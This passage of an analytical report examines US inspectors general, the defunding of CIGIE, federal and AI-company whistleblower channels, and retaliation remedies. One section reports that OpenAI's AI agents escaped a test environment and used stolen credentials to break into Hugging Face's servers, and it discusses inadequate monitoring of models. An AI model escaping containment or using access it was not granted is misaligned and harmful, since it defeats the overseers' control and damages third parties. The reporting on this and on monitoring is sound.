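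Acting inspectors general are easy to replace. By September 2025, Trump had replaced the acting heads of three offices. One of them was René Rocque at the Education Department, who had written to Congress that department officials were stonewalling an investigation into the effects of staff cuts. This sequence does not prove that Trump was punishing Rocque, but it gave other acting inspectors general reason to hesitate before sending a similar letter.

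### Loyal successors

A president needs the Senate's consent to give an ally the post permanently. By spring 2026 the Senate had confirmed eight of Trump's second-term nominees, at Veterans Affairs, Agriculture, Defense, Health and Human Services, Labor, the Small Business Administration, the CIA and the intelligence community. Most had ties to his administration. Cheryl Mason, for example, had been a senior adviser to the secretary of Veterans Affairs before she became that department's inspector general. The law requires presidents to choose inspectors general without regard to party, but in practice only the Senate can enforce this.

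Inspectors general also used to have some say in appointments, through a panel of their coordinating council, CIGIE, that reviewed possible candidates. Tammy Hull, CIGIE's acting chair until April 2026, has said that the panel no longer gives its views on presidential appointees, only on those agencies select (Government Executive's *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*).

Some of the new inspectors have openly supported or deferred to the administration they oversee. T. March Bell, at Health and Human Services, has described his role as investigating "to support the initiatives of President Trump" and the department's head. Platte Moring, at Defense, froze his staff's proposal to evaluate how the military chose targets in its strikes on boats suspected of carrying cocaine. He wanted to consult the department's leaders first and worried that the review could become "highly political".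 He also told CREW that he would not investigate another matter because the secretary had decided not to pursue it. Such voluntary deference can prevent an investigation that a defense secretary ordinarily could not forbid.

Other cases do not fit this pattern. Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman whom Trump appointed at Labor, has investigated allegations that the labor secretary, Lori Chavez-DeRemer, committed travel fraud and improperly steered grants. Her chief of staff and deputy chief of staff resigned. Joseph Cuffari, whom Trump appointed at Homeland Security in his first term, examined a $220 million advertising campaign under Secretary Kristi Noem and told Congress that her team had "systematically obstructed" his office. Executive Functions suggests that Cuffari may have succeeded because the White House wanted Noem out, but finds the Labor investigation puzzling.

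An inspector general can be loyal to a president without being loyal to a cabinet secretary. Presidents also have trouble finding out what their departments are doing, and an inspector they trust can help. Such an inspector may still be good at finding a secretary's travel fraud. Congress should worry more about policies the president himself has chosen, such as the boat strikes, because a loyal inspector has the least reason to investigate those.

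Pressure from Congress can also make a difference. Steven Stebbins, a career official who was acting inspector general at Defense before Moring, completed a very critical report on Secretary Pete Hegseth's part in "Signalgate", in which senior officials used a commercial messaging app to discuss a military strike. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee had jointly asked for that investigation, but no comparable request backed the boat-strike review.

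### Withholding money

An agency cannot easily starve a presidentially appointed inspector general of funds. Congress gives these inspectors their own appropriations, which the agency's head cannot simply move elsewhere, and they can send separate budget requests to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. Most other inspectors general depend on a share of their agency's budget.

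These arrangements protect inspectors from their agencies but not from the White House. The administration proposed cutting the inspector general offices in cabinet departments by an average of 12 percent from their 2024 levels, and some by nearly 30 percent, according to Partnership for Public Service figures cited by CREW. Congress decides how much to appropriate, but OMB controls when agencies can use the money, which it releases in portions called apportionments. An agency that spends more than its apportionment breaks the law.

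OMB used this power against CIGIE four days before the 2026 fiscal year began, when it decided to release none of the more than $27 million in the council's account. CIGIE closed on October 1, 2025. It furloughed its staff, stopped its training programs and shut down Oversight.gov, where inspectors general publish their reports. More than two dozen websites and hotlines that it hosted for individual inspectors general also went offline, so employees at their agencies lost one way to report wrongdoing. OMB said that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public", but offered no evidence.

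OMB released some of the money after 48 days, following pressure from Republican senators, and has since supplied it one quarter at a time. By the end of January 2026, CIGIE had committed $3.2 million, compared with $8.8 million by the same point a year earlier. It still had not committed $8.8 million by the end of May.

Allison Lerner, a former chair of CIGIE, wants Congress to fund the council directly instead of through contributions from inspector general offices. Direct funding would help if some offices stopped contributing, as she fears they might. But it would not have prevented the shutdown, because OMB also apportions money that Congress appropriates directly.

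### The bill to abolish CIGIE

Inspectors general elect CIGIE's chair from among themselves, and in spring 2026 they chose Mason. Within a few months, the House Oversight Committee approved H.R. 9725, which would abolish CIGIE and transfer much of its work to OMB. The committee's chairman offered a revised text for the vote, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725* (Comer, 2026), which would end every CIGIE function that the bill does not assign elsewhere. The full House had not scheduled a vote by September 24, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026).

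Supporters of the bill have a real complaint about how CIGIE disciplines inspectors general. Its Integrity Committee examines allegations against them and their senior staff, and has 150 days by law to complete an investigation. In a letter to Mason, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited a finding by GAO, Congress's auditor, that none of the five investigations completed between October 2020 and March 2025 met the limit. The fastest took 427 days and the slowest more than three years. Some final reports did not match the investigators' conclusions, and the Integrity Committee regularly failed to send Congress the legally required updates on late investigations.

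A slow process is unfair to an inspector who has done nothing wrong and to the employees of one who has. The outcome can also be inconclusive. In 2024 Cuffari's fellow inspectors recommended that President Biden consider removing him for misconduct, but he stayed in office and later investigated Noem. Lerner says the process looks like "IGs pitted against IGs" and would move these cases to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers. Mark Greenblatt, another former chair of CIGIE, agrees that the council should stop handling them, but warns that a partisan could also lead the Office of Special Counsel. Trump dismissed its previous head in 2025.

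These faults are a good reason to repair or move the Integrity Committee, but not to put OMB in charge of training and professional standards for inspectors general. OMB has little experience of audits or criminal investigations, and its director answers to the president. OMB had also just shut CIGIE down for seven weeks. In a letter published by the Project On Government Oversight (2026), 15 former inspectors general and senior watchdog officials who had served under presidents of both parties urged Congress to reject the bill. Mason, whom Trump appointed, told GAO that some mechanism for holding inspectors general accountable was critical, and agreed to work on GAO's recommendations.

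### Effects on reports and investigations

American Oversight warns that the bill would make it easier for the administration to shield itself from scrutiny. This is plausible, but Congress has not passed the bill, and American Oversight and CREW are both critics of the administration. So far, the effects on inspectors' work have been smaller, and some have more than one cause.

The best-documented effect is the loss of CIGIE's services for 48 days. The Partnership for Public Service also found a drop in inspector general reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year. Staff cuts are a likely cause, but a general government shutdown of about six weeks during that period would have reduced output under any president. CIGIE's Integrity Committee has reported that its own investigations were delayed because the offices that carry them out lost staff. The Justice Department inspector general's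 office declined to investigate allegations that the FBI had dismissed people for political reasons, and gave "limited resources" as part of its explanation.

It is much harder to tell how many investigations inspectors avoided because they feared dismissal or wanted to please the president. The *Washington Post* reported that career officials in these offices feared further cuts if the administration found their work unsatisfactory or thought them disloyal. Such fear probably affects which subjects they choose, but a congressional committee can count only the reports that an office publishes. The proposal to review the boat strikes, for example, never became a report. The public learned of it from *The New York Times*, presumably because someone who knew about it told the paper.

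## How a whistleblower's disclosure reaches an overseer

Whoever told *The New York Times* about the boat-strike review seems to have avoided the official channels. Federal law provides such channels for civil servants and intelligence staff, and California and the European Union have recently created some for employees of AI companies. In most of these channels, someone other than the overseer reads the report first and decides whether to pass it on.

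### What counts as a protected disclosure

A protected disclosure is a report whose content and recipient meet a statute's conditions, which makes it unlawful to punish the person who made it. For most of the federal civil service, the main statute is the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. It covers current employees, former employees and job applicants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)*. To be protected, they must reasonably believe their information shows that someone broke a law or regulation, abused official power, was responsible for gross waste or gross mismanagement, or put the public's health or safety in substantial and specific danger.

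An employee who is wrong is still protected if the mistake was reasonable. This helps an overseer who lacks expertise, because few people would report anything if they had to be certain first. The words "gross" and "substantial" exclude most everyday complaints about how a manager runs an office.

Court decisions later narrowed the act, leaving employees unprotected if they reported a problem as part of their normal duties or complained only to the supervisor who had caused it. This especially hurt overseers who depend on experts, because safety engineers and auditors find faults as part of their jobs and usually tell their bosses first. The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 overturned these precedents and extended protection to airport security officers.

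An employee may take most information to anyone, including a journalist. If the information is classified, or if a law specifically forbids its release, the employee has to choose an authorized recipient, such as an inspector general. In 2003, during an alert about possible hijackings, federal air marshal Robert MacLean told a reporter that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) planned to take marshals off overnight flights to save money. The TSA dropped the plan after members of Congress protested, and later fired MacLean for breaking its secrecy regulations. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in his favor, because a regulation does not count as a "law" under the relevant part of the Whistleblower Protection Act. If the Court had ruled the other way, an agency could have used its own regulations to decide which secrets a whistleblower may reveal to the public.

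The 1989 act does not cover the FBI, the CIA, the NSA or several other intelligence agencies, whose employees have separate rules.

### The Office of Special Counsel's 45-day test

Civil servants can send a disclosure to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), an independent agency within the executive branch that also investigates retaliation. Its staff first screen out duplicates and matters outside its jurisdiction. Under *Title 5, § 1213* of the U.S. Code, OSC then has 45 days to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the information reveals wrongdoing.

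This is a stricter test than reasonable belief, so the law may protect an employee for a disclosure that OSC does not pursue. OSC cannot investigate the alleged wrongdoing at this stage, so its lawyers have to judge the disclosure mostly from what the employee gives them, and they may know little about mine safety or prison accounts. An employee who can clearly document a problem has a much better chance of having OSC pursue it than one who has only noticed that something looks wrong.

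If a disclosure passes the test, the special counsel must send it to the head of the agency concerned, who must investigate and report back within 60 days, or longer if the special counsel agrees. If the disclosure fails, OSC can still send it on informally, for example to the agency's inspector general, or close the case.

An agency thus investigates the allegations against itself. It has the records and the specialists, and it can fix the problem, but its head may have the most to lose from an honest answer. Two later steps are meant to offset this conflict of interest. Under the U.S. Code, the whistleblower has 15 days to comment on the agency's report, and the special counsel decides whether its findings "appear reasonable" and whether it contains the required information. OSC then sends the report and the comments to the president and the congressional oversight committees, and publishes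 them. OSC can call a report unreasonable but cannot replace its findings.

The whistleblower's comments may be the most useful part of this process for a committee that lacks expertise. An outsider can have trouble telling a good agency report from an evasive one, and the whistleblower can point to a test the investigators skipped or a witness they never interviewed. The whistleblower can also be biased or wrong, but a committee with two conflicting accounts at least knows what to ask about. If the agency finds evidence of a crime, however, its report goes to the attorney general, and neither the whistleblower nor the public sees it.

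The procedure worked when employees of the Mine Safety and Health Administration told OSC that the agency had labeled active mines in US Pacific territories "abandoned", which let it avoid inspections that federal law requires. In 2024, while the agency's investigation was still under way, the Labor Department's inspector general issued an alert about the miners' safety. The investigation confirmed the employees' account and found that the agency had misled Congress about its inspection rates. Congress could not have learned from the figures it had been reading that they left out working mines.

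### How many disclosures get through

The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* gives these counts:

| Fiscal year | Disclosures received | Referred to agency heads | Agency reports sent to president and Congress | Substantiated, at least in part | Not substantiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 928 | 27 | 74 | 45 | 29 |
| 2023 | 1,237 | 19 | 70 | 44 | 26 |
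| 2024 | 1,757 | 28 | 43 | 34 | 8 |
| 2025 | 2,535 | 23 | 49 | 30 | 17 |

In the 2025 fiscal year OSC made 23 referrals, equal to about 0.9 percent of the disclosures it received. POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks* cites an employment law firm that counted 27 referrals and called the decrease in oversight stunning. The share fell sharply from 2.9 percent in 2022, mainly because disclosures nearly tripled. OSC made fewer referrals in 2023, under President Biden, than in 2025.

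It is unclear why referrals did not rise along with disclosures. Perhaps most of the additional disclosures were weak or outside OSC's jurisdiction, or perhaps an agency with about 123 staff can handle only a couple of dozen referrals a year, however many disclosures it receives. OSC still met the 45-day deadline in 97 percent of cases in 2025, which is impressive given the volume but does not show how carefully it read the disclosures.

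Critics also point to OSC's leadership. Trump dismissed the previous special counsel and in March 2025 made Jamieson Greer, his trade representative, the acting head. A designee has done much of the work. In a defense published in January by Government Executive (2026), OSC replied that most of its cases have nothing to do with party politics and that inaccurate criticism discourages employees from coming forward. Employees do not seem to have been deterred from filing, though the number of disclosures is a poor measure of trust or wrongdoing. PEER, an environmental whistleblower group, notes that disclosures rose from 906 in 2012 to 1,757 in 2024, but they had neared 2,000 in 2015 and fallen to 928 by 2022.

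Once OSC refers a disclosure, the agency usually confirms at least part of it. Over the four years, agencies substantiated 153 disclosures and rejected 80, a confirmation rate of about two-thirds. That is higher than one might expect when agencies investigate themselves, and it suggests that OSC chooses strong cases. But it is little evidence about the cases OSC did not choose. If only 2 percent of the roughly 2,500 disclosures it didn't refer in 2025 were sound, that would be about 50 real problems, more than the 30 that agencies confirmed that year.

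Congress will probably receive fewer of these reports in future. Agencies take so long to report that many of the reports in the table come from referrals made in earlier years. OSC forwarded 236 reports over the four years but made only 97 new referrals, too few to sustain that rate of reporting for long.

### Urgent concerns in the intelligence agencies

Intelligence employees usually cannot take classified information to a newspaper, or even to a member of Congress, without breaking the law or their agency's rules. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave intelligence employees and contractors a way to reach the two congressional intelligence committees. Despite its name, the act mainly set up a procedure, and protection against retaliation came later.

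The procedure applies to an "urgent concern". This includes a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity that involves classified information, but not a difference of opinion about policy. It also includes lying to Congress about an intelligence activity, and punishing someone for reporting an urgent concern.

The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, or to the director of national intelligence if the complaint went to the inspector general for the whole intelligence community. That official then has seven days to forward it to the committees and may add comments. A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress within 21 days.

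If the inspector general does not find a complaint credible, the employee may still contact the committees directly. Before contacting them, the employee must notify the agency's head or the DNI, through the inspector general, and follow that official's instructions for contacting them securely. These officials may not lawfully veto the contact, but they can delay it, and courts cannot review their decisions or the inspector general's.

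### The 2019 Ukraine complaint

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence officer complained that President Trump was using his office to seek foreign interference in the 2020 election. In a call on July 25, Trump had asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to look into Joe Biden, a likely opponent, and Biden's son. The officer had not heard the call and relied on what several other officials had said about it. The complaint was valuable because it combined what these officials knew separately and directed investigators to witnesses and records.

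Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, took the full 14 days allowed to review the complaint. On August 26 he told Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, that it appeared credible and was an urgent concern. If the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act applied, Maguire should then have forwarded the complaint to Congress by September 2. Instead, he consulted the White House and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

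The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the act did not apply. It reasoned that an urgent concern has to involve an intelligence activity under the DNI's authority, and that a president's diplomatic call is not one. Atkinson thought it was enough that the DNI is responsible for countering foreign interference in elections. The office's reading fits the statute's wording reasonably well, but it allowed the executive branch to overrule the inspector general in secret, in a case about the president, before the committees could form their own view.

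Congress found out only because Atkinson wrote to the House Intelligence Committee on September 9 that he had a complaint he could not hand over. He did not describe its contents, but the committee now knew what to demand, and its chairman, Adam Schiff, issued a subpoena four days later. The committees received the complaint on September 25, 44 days after the officer filed it. The same day, the White House released a record of the call that confirmed much of the officer's account. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Trump dismissed Atkinson that April.

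More than 60 inspectors general signed a letter in October 2019 warning that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would discourage whistleblowers. In 2022 Congress gave the inspector general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern. An agency head can no longer lawfully stop a complaint by disputing that decision, but the congressional committees still depend on the inspector general to tell them if the head withholds the complaint anyway.

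### A complaint about the director of national intelligence

The procedure is weakest when the person accused must pass the complaint on. In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint accusing the DNI, Tulsi Gabbard, of restricting access to a highly classified report for political reasons. On February 2, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Congress had still not seen the complaint. Within days the intelligence community's inspector general, Christopher Fox, showed a redacted version to senior members of both parties.

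Fox's predecessor, Tamara Johnson, had decided in June 2025 that the allegation against Gabbard did not appear credible. The seven-day deadline therefore did not apply, and the employee needed Gabbard's instructions to contact the committees securely. The law sets no deadline for those instructions. Gabbard denied wrongdoing and said nobody told her until December that she had to provide them. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, accepted the finding that the allegation was not credible, while Mark Warner, its senior Democrat, objected to the delay.

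Johnson may well have been right about the allegation, but a complaint about the DNI still took almost nine months to reach people outside her control. A deadline for security instructions would fix this delay without anyone having to decide who was telling the truth.

### Anonymous complaints at the Pentagon

Some intelligence agencies, including the NSA, belong to the Defense Department, whose inspectors general also receive complaints from soldiers and civilian staff. In a speech to senior officers on September 30, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of how the inspectors general handle complaints. He said there would be no more frivolous complaints, anonymous complaints or repeat complainants. At the time, the department's inspector general was investigating Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss military strikes in Yemen.

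Hegseth argued that complaints had left officers in limbo and damaged their careers. Slow investigations do harm innocent people, and an inspector often cannot ask an anonymous complainant a follow-up question. But an employee who doubts the inspector's independence has less reason to trust a promise of confidentiality, and may report anonymously or not at all. A person who complains repeatedly may be a nuisance or may have been ignored the first time. Newhouse (2025) reports in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* that watchdog groups and lawmakers from both parties expected the administration's moves to discourage whistleblowers.

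### Reports from inside AI companies

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models know things about those models that governments do not, such as how a model behaved in tests before release. Most of these companies have no inspector general, and federal civil-service laws do not cover their employees. Legislators have therefore begun to write whistleblower rules for these companies.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who report that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. Employees can also report violations of SB 53. They can report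 to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the whistleblower each month, and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. The company is likely to understand such a report better than the attorney general would, and can act on it sooner. It can also dismiss the report without any outsider learning of it.

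SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards critics had sought. An engineer who comes across a dangerous result while working on something else may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of illegal conduct, but much of what might worry the engineer about a new AI model is not clearly illegal.

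In the European Union, a whistleblower can report directly to the regulator. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, opened an encrypted online tool for people who work with the companies that supply these models. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous and still answer questions through the tool, which helps if the regulator doesn't fully understand the first report. The AI Office still has to decide which reports to investigate, and it can act only on suspected breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

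The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people than SB 53. It would protect employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their own managers about violations of federal law, security flaws that could let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. That last category would matter most, because it does not require the whistleblower to show that anyone broke a law. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by January 3, 2027, when the current term ends.

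### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to say who is a whistleblower. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August.

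On October 1, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported that safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had left OpenAI. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but it did not publicly describe the information. It also said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

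The researchers gave a different account in a letter they sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and made public on October 8. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

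*The Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some had turned on disappearing messages in chats on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI had not approved Signal for such use but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

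OpenAI can reasonably want to know what its staff tell outsiders about its security, and disappearing messages make that hard to check. But the missing messages don't show that the researchers revealed anything secret, and the researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the information was.

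SB 53 might not have helped the researchers even if their account is correct. The law does not name METR or Greenblatt as recipients, though they could probably judge a technical warning about an AI model better than most attorneys general. An employee who wants the law's protection may have to choose a recipient who understands the warning less well.

Warnings inside OpenAI had also failed to reach Congress. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to an October 29 letter from 20 House Democrats, which cites *The New York Times*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI's August 31 reply to the Democrats' earlier questions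 about the breach did not mention these warnings.

On the day of the Democrats' letter, OpenAI said that in a replay of the breach, its new monitoring system had raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that the two employees had warned about something important, though the replay doesn't show whether the monitoring they wanted would have worked as well. The Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13. As the minority in the House, they could not compel an answer.

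### Who hears first

The channels differ most in who receives the report first and in who can then stop it:

| Channel | First recipient | Who can stop or delay it | When an outside overseer learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil service, through OSC | OSC | OSC, by finding no substantial likelihood; the agency's head, by investigating slowly or badly | After the agency has investigated itself |
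| Intelligence agencies | An inspector general | The inspector general, by finding it not credible; the agency's head or the DNI, by delaying it | Within 21 days if everyone obeys the law |
| AI company's internal channel | The company | The company's managers | Perhaps never |
| SB 53, outside the company | California's attorney general or a federal authority | The recipient, by not pursuing it | Immediately |
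| EU reporting tool | The AI Office | The AI Office, by not pursuing it | Immediately |

People who understand a whistleblower's report well tend to work for the accused institution. An AI company can often tell within hours whether a warning about its model is serious, and a mine inspector's superiors know which mines are open. An attorney general or a congressional committee has less reason to suppress the report but may not realize how serious it is.

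The intelligence procedure is the best compromise in principle, because the inspector general is close enough to the work to check a complaint and has a duty to both the agency and Congress. But it depends heavily on one official. Atkinson could have stayed silent about the Ukraine complaint, but he told Congress that it existed. A president can dismiss an inspector general who does this, or appoint one who would stay silent.

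An overseer could reduce this dependence by receiving a brief notice of every report on the day an employee files it, and the details after someone has checked them. OSC could send such notices to congressional committees without revealing names or secrets. The committees could not read thousands of disclosures a year carefully, but they could ask why an agency had received 40 complaints about the same laboratory and OSC had referred none.

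## Retaliation against people who report, and the remedies

Telling Congress about every report on the day an employee files it would help only if employees file reports. An employee who has seen something wrong has to weigh the good a report might do against what it might cost. The choice can be written as an inequality, in which the employee reports if

aG + W > rC.

G is the value the employee puts on ending the wrongdoing, a is the chance that a report will end it, and W is any reward. On the other side, r is the chance of retaliation, meaning harm done to someone because they reported, and C is the size of that harm. C can be very large, since a dismissal may reduce a whistleblower's earnings for years.

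Suppose an engineer would give up $30,000 to see a dangerous fault fixed, and thinks a report has a 40 percent chance of getting it fixed. Reporting is then worth $12,000 to her. If she also faces a one-in-three chance of retaliation that would cost her $150,000, her expected loss is $50,000, so she stays silent. Without a reward, she would report only if the chance of retaliation were below 8 percent. The fault might cost the public $10 million, but she would get almost none of that saving and would bear the whole cost of retaliation.

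Few people make this calculation, and some report out of duty whatever the risk, but the inequality still shows what each legal protection does. Confidentiality lowers r. A stay, an order that suspends a dismissal or transfer while someone investigates it, lowers C. To include compensation, suppose the employee has a chance s of winning a remedy worth R. The right-hand side then becomes r(C − sR). Back pay and damages raise R, and a lighter burden of proof raises s. Both may also lower r, because a manager who expects to lose a case is less likely to retaliate.

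Compensation alone would not persuade the engineer to report. A 25 percent chance of recovering $100,000 lowers her expected cost from $50,000 to about $41,700. Even if she were certain to recover $100,000, her expected cost would be about $16,700, more than the $12,000 of good she expects. She would report if the law made retaliation rare, or if she were more confident that somebody would act on her report.

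### How often reporters suffer reprisal

The one-in-three chance in this example comes from two surveys of federal employees by the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears their appeals against dismissal and other penalties. In both the 1992 and 2010 surveys, about a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and thought they had been identified said they had experienced threats or acts of reprisal.

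This figure could be too high or too low. Some employees probably blamed their report for a bad appraisal they would have received anyway. But the survey went to current government employees, so it missed anyone an agency had already driven out. The figure is also little help in estimating the risk to people who stay anonymous.

Surveys of private employees vary much more. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's surveys of American workers, the share of reporters who said they had suffered retaliation rose from 22 percent in 2013 to 44 percent in 2017 and 79 percent in 2020. I doubt that actual retaliation became almost four times as common in seven years. The answers depend on what people count as retaliation, which can range from dismissal to a colleague's coldness. The federal figure is steadier, but it is old, and I would not put much weight on the exact fraction.

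### Proving a federal claim

If an agency dismisses or demotes an employee, or suspends them for more than 14 days, the employee can appeal directly to the MSPB and raise retaliation as a defense. For a lesser penalty, such as an unwanted transfer, the employee must first complain to OSC. If OSC closes the case or does not act, the employee can take it to the MSPB through an "individual right of action." An administrative judge hears the appeal. The losing side can ask the Board's members to review the judge's decision, and a federal court can review the Board's decision.

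The employee has to prove that she made a protected disclosure, that the agency took or threatened a personnel action against her, and that the disclosure was a contributing factor in that action. It need not have been the main reason. Timing can be enough to prove that it contributed, if the manager knew about the disclosure and acted soon afterwards.

If she succeeds, the agency must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure, which is a harder standard than the employee's "more likely than not". Suppose an accountant reports false invoices in March, and in May a manager who knew of the report dismisses her for lateness. The agency would need to show, for example, that she was late and that it had dismissed equally late accountants who had reported nothing. It makes sense to put this burden on the agency because it has the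 personnel files and knows why it acted.

The standard of proof sometimes decides a case. In *Sara Giachetti v. Department of Veterans Affairs*, the Merit Systems Protection Board reversed an administrative judge's ruling against a logistics director at the department because the department had not proved by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken one of its actions against her anyway.

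### What happens to the claims

Such victories are rare. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Annual Performance Report for FY 2025* (2026) covers 118 individual-right-of-action appeals in which judges reached the merits of a claim of reprisal for whistleblowing. They found reprisal in six, or 5 percent. Judges found no reprisal in another 57 appeals, in which employees raised it as a defense to a dismissal or similar penalty.

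Only some of these employees lost because they failed to meet their own burden of proof. In 49 of the 118 appeals, the employee proved that a protected disclosure had contributed to the agency's action, but the agency convinced the judge that it would have acted anyway. Agencies won 49 of the 55 cases decided under the clear-and-convincing standard, or 89 percent, a high rate for a standard that Congress meant to be hard to meet.

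Agencies presumably settle many of the cases they expect to lose, so the 5 percent success rate understates employees' chances. That year, 578 individual-right-of-action appeals of this kind were decided, and judges dismissed 154 of them in a form that lets the employee file again. About a quarter of the other 424 appeals (105) ended in a settlement. But some settlements may be small payments to end a nuisance, and the Board's figures do not show how much anyone received.

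OSC gets most of its results by negotiation too. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel reports these figures for complaints about prohibited personnel practices, a category that includes retaliation and other abuses such as nepotism:

| Fiscal year | Complaints closed | Cases with a favorable outcome | Share of closed complaints | Favorable cases involving whistleblower reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
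| 2021 | 2,390 | 295 | 12.3% | 223 |
| 2022 | 2,382 | 310 | 13.0% | 261 |
| 2023 | 2,879 | 289 | 10.0% | 234 |
| 2024 | 3,768 | 318 | 8.4% | 257 |
| 2025 | 6,210 | 295 | 4.8% | 219 |

The number of favorable outcomes barely changed while complaints more than doubled, much as OSC's referrals of disclosures stayed flat. Mass dismissals of new employees in early 2025 probably brought in many complaints unrelated to whistleblowing, so the fall to 4.8 percent does not mean that a typical whistleblower's chances fell by half. But OSC's budget has stayed at about $31.6 million for three years, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, so it could hardly have investigated twice as many complaints with equal care.

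Some of the settlements are large. One agency's chief financial officer complained to the agency's leaders, its inspector general and Congress, then lost a security clearance and later the job. The officer received $600,000. Managers seem to run less risk. OSC negotiated 46 disciplinary actions in 2025, but in five years it filed no complaints asking the MSPB to discipline anyone, and it asked the Board only once to order a remedy for an employee.

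Delay also makes a remedy less useful, because an employee who waits four years to get a job back will usually have found another one or lost a house by then. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2026) examined 73 retaliation cases that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general opened and closed between fiscal years 2018 and 2025. Thirty-nine of the investigations took more than three years. The inspector general substantiated retaliation in 11 cases. The law gave the secretary 30 days to decide on a remedy in each, and the secretary missed the deadline every time. By May 2026 the secretary had agreed to corrective action in five of these cases and had not decided the other six.

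### The removals of Dellinger and Harris

The Office of Special Counsel has leverage in negotiations only if agencies believe it will take them to the Merit Systems Protection Board and that the Board will rule. In early 2025, Trump removed the head of the Office and a member of the Board, and both challenged their removals in court.

In February, President Trump fired Hampton Dellinger, whom President Biden had appointed to a five-year term as special counsel. By law, a president could dismiss him only for cause, and Judge Amy Berman Jackson soon reinstated him. She wrote that the special counsel is "supposed to withstand the winds of political change" and protect employees from officials of either party. On March 5, an appeals court let Trump remove him while the case continued, according to Roll Call's *Appeals court allows Trump removal of Hampton Dellinger*. Dellinger dropped his lawsuit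 the next day.

During his few weeks back in office, Dellinger had asked the MSPB to suspend the dismissals of thousands of probationary employees, who are mostly new to their jobs. On the day he lost in the appeals court, the Board suspended the dismissals at the Department of Agriculture for 45 days. Later in the same fiscal year, under new leadership, OSC filed a brief opposing probationary employees who wanted the Board to review their dismissals. It argued that agencies may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. That may be the better reading of the law, but employees had reason to notice that OSC switched sides after its leadership changed.

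Cathy Harris, a Democrat on the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), left office three times in two months. She was reinstated after her first dismissal, and the Board's *FAQs Absence of Board Quorum* (2025) gives March 28 as the date of her second departure, April 7 as her return and April 9 as her final departure. In December an appeals court upheld her dismissal two to one because it found that the Board wields substantial executive power. Judge Florence Pan dissented and warned that politics could soon influence "every hiring decision and action by any government agency", according to Michigan Public's *Appeals court hands Trump a victory*. The Supreme Court declined to hear Harris's case on June 30, 2026, a day after *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*.

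### A board that often cannot vote

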